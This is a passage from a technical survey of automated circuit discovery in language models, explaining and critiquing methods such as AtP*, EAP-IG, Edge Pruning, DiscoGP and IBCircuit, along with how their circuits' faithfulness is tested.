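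(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ over layers of | estimate with that layer blocked |

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example above has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, which is 1.00 in absolute value. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is therefore (1.00 + 0 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10. It matches the real effect exactly only by coincidence, but it is no longer near zero.

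The evidence that cancellation caused the errors in practice is mixed. In one experiment, GradDrop corrected three large errors among MLP neurons. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which indicates heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so a direct and an indirect effect could not have cancelled, though several indirect effects may have.

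### What AtP\* gained

The tests used four open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the units were the query, key, value and output of each attention head. In another, they were single MLP neurons. Both sets treated each token position as a separate unit. Real patching takes a lot of computation with units this small, because there are so many of them. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron units.

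Some tests used a single prompt pair, built from an IOI sentence, a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, or two unrelated passages of text. Others averaged results across 120 IOI pairs or across 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and check the units with the largest effects. They compared this with an ideal search that checks units in the right order from the start. The alternatives to attribution patching included patching units one at a time, patching fixed blocks and then testing the units inside the most promising ones, and subsampling. Subsampling patches many random sets of units and, for each unit, compares the average effect of the sets that contain it with that of the sets that do not.

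Plain attribution patching beat all of these, and AtP\* improved on it further. The paper plots the compute required for each model and task but gives no single overall figure for the gain. For attention units on the city prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model, the softmax correction produced most of the improvement. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, so it can raise the average compute required even when it recovers a few important units that would otherwise be missed. It also helps less over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair often do not cancel on another. Based on these results, the paper recommends the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair, the softmax correction alone for attention units over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

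The estimates were only slightly worse on the unrelated passages, so they do not seem to need carefully matched prompts. The direction of patching mattered more. On the 120 IOI pairs, AtP\* was notably worse at estimating the effects of denoising than those of noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

They also developed a way to check for missed units without patching each one. The researcher sets aside the top-scoring units and patches random sets of the rest. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single unit that the scores missed. The test assumes that the units' effects roughly add up, which is false for redundant components. Patching one redundant component alone also has almost no effect, so AtP\* can rank units perfectly by their single-patch effects and still leave out both members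 of a redundant pair.

All these experiments scored components, but Kramár and colleagues also describe a version for edges, which keeps the softmax correction and leaves out GradDrop. Edge scores already separate the routes by which a component influences the output, so opposing effects can appear as separate edges with opposite signs.

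## Integrated gradients and the test of faithfulness

AtP\* corrects for a flat gradient only in the attention softmax. In the same year, Hanna and colleagues proposed a more general correction, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. To judge the results, they ran each circuit and measured its faithfulness, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly counted how much of a hand-found circuit a method recovered.

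### A flat gradient at the clean input

EAP gives an activation a score close to zero if the metric is flat at the clean input, however much the metric changes between there and the corrupted input. Suppose the metric is min(1, 2z) for an activation z, which rises to 1 at z = 0.5 and then stays level. With a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 0, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but EAP scores the activation 0 because the slope at z = 1 is zero.

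The estimate here is wrong, unlike in cases of redundancy, where a score of zero correctly estimates the effect of patching one component alone.

Researchers who study which parts of an input drive a model's output had already run into flat gradients. One of their methods scores each input token by multiplying the change in its embedding, relative to some baseline input, by the gradient. The formula is almost the same as EAP's. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the single gradient with its average along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their score for input dimension i is

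(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where F is the network's output. For an image network the baseline could be a black image, and for a text model an embedding of zeros.

The scores of all the dimensions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs. This follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. In the example of min(1, 2z), the slope is 2 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The average is 1, so moving from the clean to the corrupted value gets a score of −1, which is the actual change in the output.

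### From inputs to edges

EAP-IG uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline. A model can't read a text that lies halfway between two sentences, but it can run on a blend of their embeddings. Let e be the embeddings of the clean prompt and e′ those of the corrupted one. The score of the edge from u to v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σ from k = 1 to m of gᵥ( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) )

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the two prompts, and gᵥ is the gradient of the metric at v's input, now taken on each blended input in turn. With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use a loss equal to minus the metric, which only reverses the sign.

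The model recomputes its internal activations for each blend, and they do not necessarily move in a straight line as the embeddings do. The guarantee that the scores add up to the total change, which holds for inputs, therefore does not hold exactly for edges.

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so the number of passes grows with m but not with the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5 after trying values from 2 to 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits for Greater-Than, while three or more all gave similar results. It is surprising that so few steps are enough, because integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 to come within 5% of the true integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that matched prompts may be closer together than a photograph and a black image, or that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

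A simpler baseline, which Nanda suggested, supports the second explanation. It averages just two gradients, those on the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. Most of the improvement over EAP seems to come from evaluating the gradient somewhere other than the clean prompt, and the exact path matters less.

The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is not zero on them. The gradient is zero on the clean prompt, so EAP cannot use KL divergence.

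### Both redundant components get a score

In the running example, y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and both components pass on an input that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. At a fraction α of the way from corrupted to clean, a = b = α. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b = 1 − α, and its average over the path is

∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − α) dα = 1/2

The score of a is (0 − 1) · 1/2 = −0.5, and by symmetry b also scores −0.5. The two scores sum to the true change of −1.

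With five steps, the slopes are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. They average 0.4, so each component scores −0.4. The sum falls short because it includes the clean end of the path, where the slope is 0, but not the corrupted end, where it is 1.

EAP on the clean prompt finds neither component, and ACDC keeps one. Attribution patching from the corrupted prompt finds both, but it misses both inputs of a logical AND. EAP-IG finds both components in either case. For y = ab, the slope with respect to a is α, which also averages 1/2, so the exact scores are again −0.5 each.

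The drawback is that the scores can't distinguish the OR from the AND. They also no longer estimate the effect of patching one component, which is 0 for the OR and −1 for the AND.

### Turning scores into a circuit

Syed and colleagues kept the n edges with the highest absolute scores. Some of these edges may contribute nothing to the circuit. A node with no outgoing edge in the circuit can't affect the output, and a node with no incoming edge receives only corrupted inputs, so it behaves as if outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues removed such nodes along with their edges, and repeated this until no such nodes were left.

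Pruning can destroy a circuit that looked reasonable. Consider a graph with components A, B and C and these absolute scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| input → A | 0.8 |
| A → B | 0.7 |
| C → logits | 0.5 |
| input → C | 0.3 |
| B → logits | 0.2 |

The top three edges are input → A, A → B and C → logits. Pruning removes B because it has no outgoing edge, which leaves A without one, so A is removed too. C is also removed because it has no incoming edge, and this leaves the circuit empty.

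Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search that grows the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step, it looks at the edges leading into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with its source node. Here it adds C → logits first, then input → C, then B → logits. Pruning removes B, which has no incoming edge, and leaves a working path from the input through C to the logits.

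The search gives every node it keeps an outgoing edge, but it can leave a node without an incoming edge, as B shows. Starting from the input could instead leave nodes without outgoing edges. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with circuits built by patching each edge separately and using the measured change as its score. These circuits show how EAP would perform if its estimates were perfect. Better circuits are still possible, because testing edges one at a time misses interactions that ACDC would catch.

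They wanted circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges, which is about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. They tested circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 when none with 1,000 edges was faithful.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Patching quickly passes 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
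| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Patching leads up to 500 edges, but EAP and EAP-IG also exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a number above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits |
| Capital-Country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoids this failure |
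| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG using KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP only about half |

EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task. Real patching still did better than EAP-IG on IOI when the metric was the logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. With the logit difference, EAP-IG's IOI circuits fell well short of the 85% target.

The subject-verb agreement task shows that a few wrong scores can badly damage a circuit. Pruning left EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits empty because so many of their heads had no incoming edges. In its 1,000-edge circuit, 807 edges survived, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues trace much of the failure to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. A faithful circuit needs this edge, but EAP, unlike every other method, did not give it a high score.

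The hypernymy result is less impressive than it looks. The circuit has 2,000 edges, about 6% of the graph, which is well over the intended size. It was also more faithful than the circuits built from real patching, but Hanna and colleagues warn that this may be because it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG works better because it estimates patching effects more accurately. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with the ranking from real patching. EAP-IG was closer mainly among the top 50 edges. Since most edges hardly matter, a method can rank them poorly and still find a good circuit if it gets the top few right.

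Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, using 100 examples per task. Wherever the methods differed, EAP-IG did better. They left out real patching because it required too much computation. The slowest remaining step was measuring faithfulness, not scoring the edges.

### High overlap, low faithfulness

A circuit can contain nearly all the nodes in the manual circuit and still not work. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that included at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than scored 0.51. The IOI circuit may have failed partly because the manual circuit leaves out the MLPs, so a circuit can match it closely without containing the connections to MLPs that the model needs.

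Overlap with a reference circuit can be a misleading measure of faithfulness even when that circuit comes from real patching rather than manual work. On subject-verb agreement, at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. But EAP's circuit was far less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which overlap counts as just one edge among hundreds.

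Researchers also use overlap to argue that a model solves two tasks in the same way. To test this, Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across all pairs, this overlap correlated with faithfulness on the other task (correlation of 0.86).

That figure is high mainly because the extreme cases are easy to predict. Circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits succeed. Moderate overlap is much less informative:

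| Circuits | Node overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy and Capital-Country | 0.58 | 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit on capitals, 0.2 in reverse |
| Greater-Than with prices and with number sequences | 0.64 | High in both directions |

Overlap is the same in both directions, so no formula based on it could predict both 0.61 and 0.2. The hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, so it is more likely to include whatever another task needs. Its success on capitals may be due more to its size than to a shared mechanism. Hanna and colleagues also tried a one-directional measure, the share of one circuit that the other contains, but it overestimated the similarity of several pairs.

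These results weaken the earlier comparisons between ACDC, EAP and the pruning methods, which relied mostly on AUC. Faithfulness directly measures whether a circuit can do the task, and researchers can compute it without a manually identified circuit for comparison.

However, a circuit can be faithful and still leave out a redundant component, which a faithfulness test would not detect. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that many different circuits can be equally faithful. They selected edges by absolute score partly to keep components that work against the answer, but they did not test completeness because they considered it too demanding to test and hard to define well.

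### Different paths and different gradients

Later methods change the path, the gradient or the data used to compute the scores. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that EAP-IG still spends too much of its path in flat regions. On an IOI edge they examined, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line. EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that starts at the clean activation and, at each step, moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. They report improvements in faithfulness of up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

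Flat stretches matter because the method uses only five sample points and wastes some of them there. They would not affect an exact integral, since the metric does not change along them. In exchange for avoiding them, the new path loses the guarantee that the scores add up to the total change. On a curved path, that guarantee requires multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so their scores lack the guarantee even at the level of inputs.

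*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still uses a single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes a model's output back through its layers according to a separate rule for each type of layer. In a transformer, the rules treat the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constants. Nanda, a co-author, had earlier found that layer normalisation distorts attribution patching.

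Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated effects with real patching effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large over 100 IOI prompt pairs. The correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. This is a large gain on the components that attribution patching handles worst, but the test covered whole components rather than edges and did not compare relevance patching with EAP-IG. In a separate test on sparse features, relevance patching produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

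All these methods give each edge a single score for the whole prompt, so effects at different token positions can cancel out. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* avoids this by giving each position its own copy of every component, which makes the graph much larger.

Every method so far also needs corrupted prompts, and a different corruption can lead to a different circuit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead write five paraphrases of each prompt and average the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights across them. They collect these averages for 100 prompts and use singular value decomposition, separately for each layer's heads and its MLP, to find the few directions in which most of the gradients lie. A head ranks high if it contributes a lot to those directions and if the gradients in its layer point consistently the same way.

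On IOI in GPT-2 small, the new method's ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the 26-head manual circuit, as do EAP-IG's. Over the full ranking of 144 heads, EAP and its variants agree with the manual circuit better than the new method does. On three of the twelve tasks, the new method needed roughly 20 to 40 heads to account for 80% of the heads' combined effect, while EAP-IG needed 5 to 15.

The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices, so it gives no information about edges. Researchers must also still prepare prompts. The paraphrases must keep the final word and the critical names or numbers intact without hinting at the answer.

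### EAP-IG as a ready-made tool

By 2026, researchers were using EAP-IG to study behaviours far less neatly defined than IOI. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied why language models express high confidence in wrong answers, using two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The clean prompt contained the model's own wrong answer, and the corrupted prompt contained the right one. The metric was the average logit of six high ratings minus that of six low ones.

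They tested the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, fewer than 0.6% of either model's total, and found that these recovered more than 70% of the effect in each setting. The faithfulness curves levelled off above 85%. Removing the same edges from the full model eliminated 74 to 79% of the metric. They call this second test completeness, but it measures whether the circuit is necessary, and Wang and colleagues had proposed a different criterion under that name.

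Zhao and colleagues found that several early MLPs in the Llama model had high EAP-IG scores but no effect when ablated one at a time. They interpret these MLPs as relays that do not drive the behaviour themselves. The MLPs could also be redundant, since a redundant component in the running example has a high EAP-IG score and no effect when removed alone. Ablating the early MLPs together, while leaving the other components intact, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

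*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), by members of the same University of Virginia group, used EAP-IG to edit a model's knowledge. An edited model may state a new fact correctly but fail to use it in a question that takes several steps. For each fact, the researchers found a circuit for the multi-step question and fine-tuned only that circuit. In a test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, accuracy on multi-step questions was 67.7%, compared with 39.3% when they updated the whole model and 15.1% when they used the same number of random edges.

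They judged the circuits by how well the edits worked, which is weaker evidence than a faithfulness test. The large advantage over random edges shows that EAP-IG finds useful places to make changes, but not that the model could still answer the questions with everything outside the selected edges ablated. They also selected edges by score alone, without the greedy search, so some of the edges may not be on any path from the input to the output.

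## Edge Pruning: learned masks on connections

EAP-IG scores each edge without considering which other edges will be present, then assembles the highest-scoring edges into a circuit. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) returned to the learned gates of subnetwork probing, but placed them on edges instead of components and trained them all together.

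### A separate sum for every component

Edge Pruning freezes the model's weights and gives each edge j → i a gate zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

Σ over all edges j → i of [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · y′ⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the output of j in the current run and y′ⱼ its stored output on the corrupted prompt. This is the formula for running a circuit, except that the number for each edge can now lie between 0 and 1. An edge with a gate of 0.5 carries the midpoint of the clean and corrupted values, and gradient descent can move it in either direction.

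An ordinary transformer has no place for such gates because it adds every output to the residual stream, and all later components read the same sum. Suppose one number in u's output is 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. If the gate from u to v is 1 and the gate from u to w is 0.25, v should receive 2 and w should receive 0.25 · 2 + 0.75 · (−1) = −0.25, but a single running total can't supply both values.

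Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep the outputs in a list, which they call a disentangled residual stream, and each component sums its own mixture from that list. In GPT-2 small, the logits take input from 157 earlier nodes, so by that point the list holds 157 clean and 157 corrupted vectors for each token position, while the ordinary stream holds one vector.

### Training towards a target size

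The gates follow the hard concrete distribution, so many of them settle at exactly 0 or 1. The loss is

KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

where s is the current sparsity, meaning the share of edges with closed gates, and t is the target. The two λ terms are the augmented Lagrangian that Wang, Wohlwend and Lei had used to control the size of pruned models. A run on GPT-2 small takes 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each, and t rises in a straight line from 0 over the first 2,500. Sparsity usually ends up slightly below t, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting t above 1, which no circuit can reach.

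With gates on edges alone, training tended to get stuck at low sparsity. The researchers added a gate for each component that multiplies the gates on all its outgoing edges, so closing one component gate removes many edges. The paper is inconsistent about whether the component gates had their own sparsity target on GPT-2 small. The main text describes a target only for edges, while the appendix lists component targets such as 0.72.

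At the end of training, every gate must be set to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues use the average gate value as the share of gates to keep open, then search for a threshold that keeps that share. For example, gates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 average 0.5, so two of the four stay open, and any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 works. A user who wants a circuit of an exact size can pick a different threshold.

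### Results on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks. Unlike earlier studies, they tested the circuits on prompts that the search had not used. On IOI with a single template, and on choosing "he" or "she" after a name, Edge Pruning's larger circuits were about as faithful as those from the other methods, and its small ones were slightly more faithful. On Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates, its circuits were much more faithful. They suggest that testing edges one at a time, or estimating their effects from gradients, works well enough when the prompts are nearly identical or there are only two possible answers.

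On IOI with 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges (roughly 400) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% (roughly 1,050). Matching ACDC may not require much faithfulness, though. In a separate test, ACDC's circuit with 3.4% of the edges had a KL divergence of 0.92. If the model is certain of the right name, a circuit that guesses between the two names does better, with a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69.

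Comparing the methods by KL divergence also favours Edge Pruning, which trains its gates on that metric, while EAP cannot use it. But Edge Pruning also led on the task metrics in all four tasks. The missing comparison with subnetwork probing is a more serious gap. Bhaskar and colleagues omitted that method because, they write, Conmy and colleagues had found it much worse than ACDC. But with KL divergence and corrupted activations, the two methods' edge-level AUCs differed by less than 0.05 on each language task. Including subnetwork probing would have shown how much of the improvement comes from putting gates on edges and how much from training gates at all.

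The researchers also varied the number of IOI prompts, keeping about 3.4% of the edges and using one H100 GPU for every run:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 400 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

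Edge Pruning takes about the same time across dataset sizes because it runs a fixed 3,000 steps, which process 96,000 prompts in total. With a dataset of only 200 prompts, it uses each one 480 times. EAP is about 130 times faster with 200 prompts, but its circuits don't improve with more data because averaging over more prompts doesn't correct a gradient that is misleading on each of them.

Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of the two tracr programs, using zero ablation. ACDC had done the same, so this result does not show that either method is better.

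### A model with 13 billion parameters

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model from Meta with 3.87 million edges in its graph. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that state the task as an instruction and another for prompts that give three worked examples instead. They then ran each circuit on both kinds of prompt:

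| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the overlap of 653 edges is good evidence that the circuits have a common core. However, the circuits match the model less closely than their accuracies suggest. On prompts with an instruction, the circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 points below the model's, but the circuit and the model give different answers on 10% of the prompts.

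A circuit with over 1,000 edges is still hard to understand, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only one pair of its attention heads. One head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and the other attends from the next operand to the operator. The researchers suspect that the pair computes the value of the expression, but they did not test this with interventions.

### What a circuit costs

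Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, while a run on GPT-2 small takes about 45 minutes on a single GPU. The separate lists of activations account for much of the extra memory. Every new task needs a new training run, and Bhaskar and colleagues trained new gates for each sparsity they plotted. A single EAP run, by contrast, ranks all the edges.

The sparsity schedule needs tuning as well. On the tracr program that reverses a list, it was easy to make the penalty too weak or too strong, and a stable result took 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the other program.

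Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this on IOI in GPT-2 small in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They used EAP with a generous threshold to discard the least promising edges, set the starting values of the gates from the EAP scores, and then ran Edge Pruning. This took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was almost unchanged, at 0.188 compared with 0.190, while the logit difference fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.42.

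### Judging edges together

Gu and colleagues also looked at the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In small circuits, EAP lost some of these heads because their individual scores were low, while the combined method kept all four. The main advantage of training the gates together is that an edge's gradient depends on the current state of all the other gates, so an edge can become more important as others close.

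Suppose the two redundant components from the earlier example of competing gates again have loss 1 − y, but each open gate adds a penalty of c instead of 0.1. For any c between 0 and 1, the best solution keeps exactly one component, and it can be either one. The total is then c, compared with 2c for keeping both and 1 for keeping neither. Fractional gates don't change this, because setting both to 0.5 incurs at least as large a penalty as opening one fully but gives y = 0.75. The best solution therefore never discards both components, whereas EAP may, but it still leaves out one of them. For a logical AND, where y = ab, the same objective keeps both components as long as c is below 1/2.

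The resulting circuit for the OR is small and perfectly faithful, but it omits a real backup component. Using a target size instead of a fixed penalty would not solve the problem. Even if the target leaves room for the second component, the loss is zero with or without it, so training does not favor it over an irrelevant edge.

Repeated runs on GPT-2 small are consistent with this kind of arbitrary choice. Bhaskar and colleagues trained gates from 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. Sparsity and faithfulness hardly varied between runs, but the selected edges did. For most pairs of circuits, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one was between 0.5 and 0.7. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each would score 0.6 if they shared 750. Some of the 250 unshared edges in each circuit may be interchangeable backups, and others may not matter much.

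### DiscoGP and IBCircuit

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a related method, DiscoGP, which learns gates for individual weights as well as edges. A closed gate passes on zero instead of a corrupted value. The loss rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer and penalises its size. For completeness, DiscoGP also runs the model without the circuit and adds a penalty unless the answers are close to random guesses.

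In the running example, the completeness term can keep the backup, b, in the circuit. If the circuit contains only a, the remainder contains b and still outputs 1. If the term adds a penalty k whenever the remainder can do the task, the total is c + k for one component and 2c for both, so the best solution keeps both when k is greater than c.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP found a circuit with 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges that chose the right name every time. An ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges was right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the test favours DiscoGP because it sets everything outside the circuit to zero, as DiscoGP does during training, whereas ACDC searched with patched activations.

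Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation as the stricter test. They found that an edge's clean and corrupted activations on IOI had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and they argue that a patched edge may therefore still carry information about the task. But matched prompts differ only in a name or two, so their activations should be similar, and high overall similarity does not show that the information about those names survives.

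Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, removed the need for corrupted prompts during the search. A gate λ mixes an activation h with random noise ε:

λ · h + (1 − λ) · ε

The noise matches the activation's mean and variance across the batch. The loss is the sum of the KL divergence from the full model and a term that limits how much information passes through the gates. This applies the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only as much information about an input as a prediction requires.

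When selecting attention heads, IBCircuit matched the manual IOI circuit better than ACDC, attribution patching and subnetwork probing did, but it fell behind ACDC on Greater-Than. Its smallest circuits for that task also performed worse than ACDC's. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many right answers. That explanation is incomplete, because IBCircuit beat both ACDC and EAP on the same task when it selected edges. Bian and colleagues did not compare IBCircuit with Edge Pruning or DiscoGP.

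### Finding a circuit or building one

A model with 32,000 edges has an enormous number of subgraphs, and some may do the task in a way the full model does not. A method that optimises its choice of edges could find one of these. This objection applies to any search for faithful circuits, but learning masks is a more thorough search than most.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for such alternatives. They took DiscoGP's edge gates and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier result. In GPT-2 small, they found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges and each answer IOI prompts perfectly with everything else set to zero.

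Each subgraph also appears complete, since the rest of the model scores only about 46%. Yet removing the first subgraph leaves all but 96 of the second's edges in place. Either those 96 edges are vital, or the thousands of other edges that remain interfere with the rest of the second subgraph. The failure of the remaining edges is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backup. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that the model normally supports the task in several ways at once, unlike backup heads, which become active only after an ablation. But the experiment shows only that both subgraphs work in isolation, and the intact model may use one, both or neither in that form.

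Stronger evidence for the objection comes from models built to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero and pruned them to find a small circuit for each task. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and then trained masks on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have created the behaviour.

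Drori also found misleading circuits for real tasks. In one, a head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, although the same head attends strongly to the name in the full model. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 pruning runs that learned the training task well gave it a probability near 0.

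Edge Pruning avoids part of this problem. Drori trained masks on correct answers, while Edge Pruning trains its gates to match the full model's output, so its training does not reward finding a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori also used zero ablation, which shrinks the residual stream. The final layer normalisation then magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can have an unusually large effect. Edge Pruning's corrupted activations should keep the stream closer to its normal size. However, matching the model's output on a narrow set of prompts does not guarantee a match on others, so the problem with the two names could still arise.

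Researchers have proposed several controls:

- Repeat the search on a model without the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's weights, and *Break It Down* (2023) repeats mask training on randomly initialised networks. If the method still finds a working circuit, its success on the trained model is weak evidence.
- Compare how much each edge matters in the circuit and in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues found that every edge they tested that was important to the model was also important to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, as a does in the running example if b is missing. The test covers only edges inside the circuit, so it cannot detect everything the circuit leaves out.
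- Test necessity and specificity. *MechRL* (2026) checks that removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour, and that a random subgraph of the same size fails. It also checks for components that earlier manual studies found. The random subgraph is an easy comparison, since an artificial solution would beat it too.
- Freeze the layer normalisation at the full model's scale. Drori found that this made circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on new prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one.
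- Ablate varying subsets of the parts outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary, instead of all of them at once. A commenter on Drori's post recommended this because a mask can otherwise remove important parts whose effects happen to cancel.

Checking a circuit's KL divergence on new prompts is useful but not sufficient. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on held-out prompts. The methods included EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and one that learns masks on edges. Some disagreement is expected, because a small change in probabilities can reverse a close decision. But when Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's activations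 in 100 selected cases, the preference reversed in 96, which suggests the replaced activations were partly responsible.

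## From hand-found circuits to shared benchmarks

Most early comparisons between ACDC, EAP and subnetwork probing measured how much of a hand-found circuit each method recovered. These circuits were a weak standard, but researchers had no other for trained language models.

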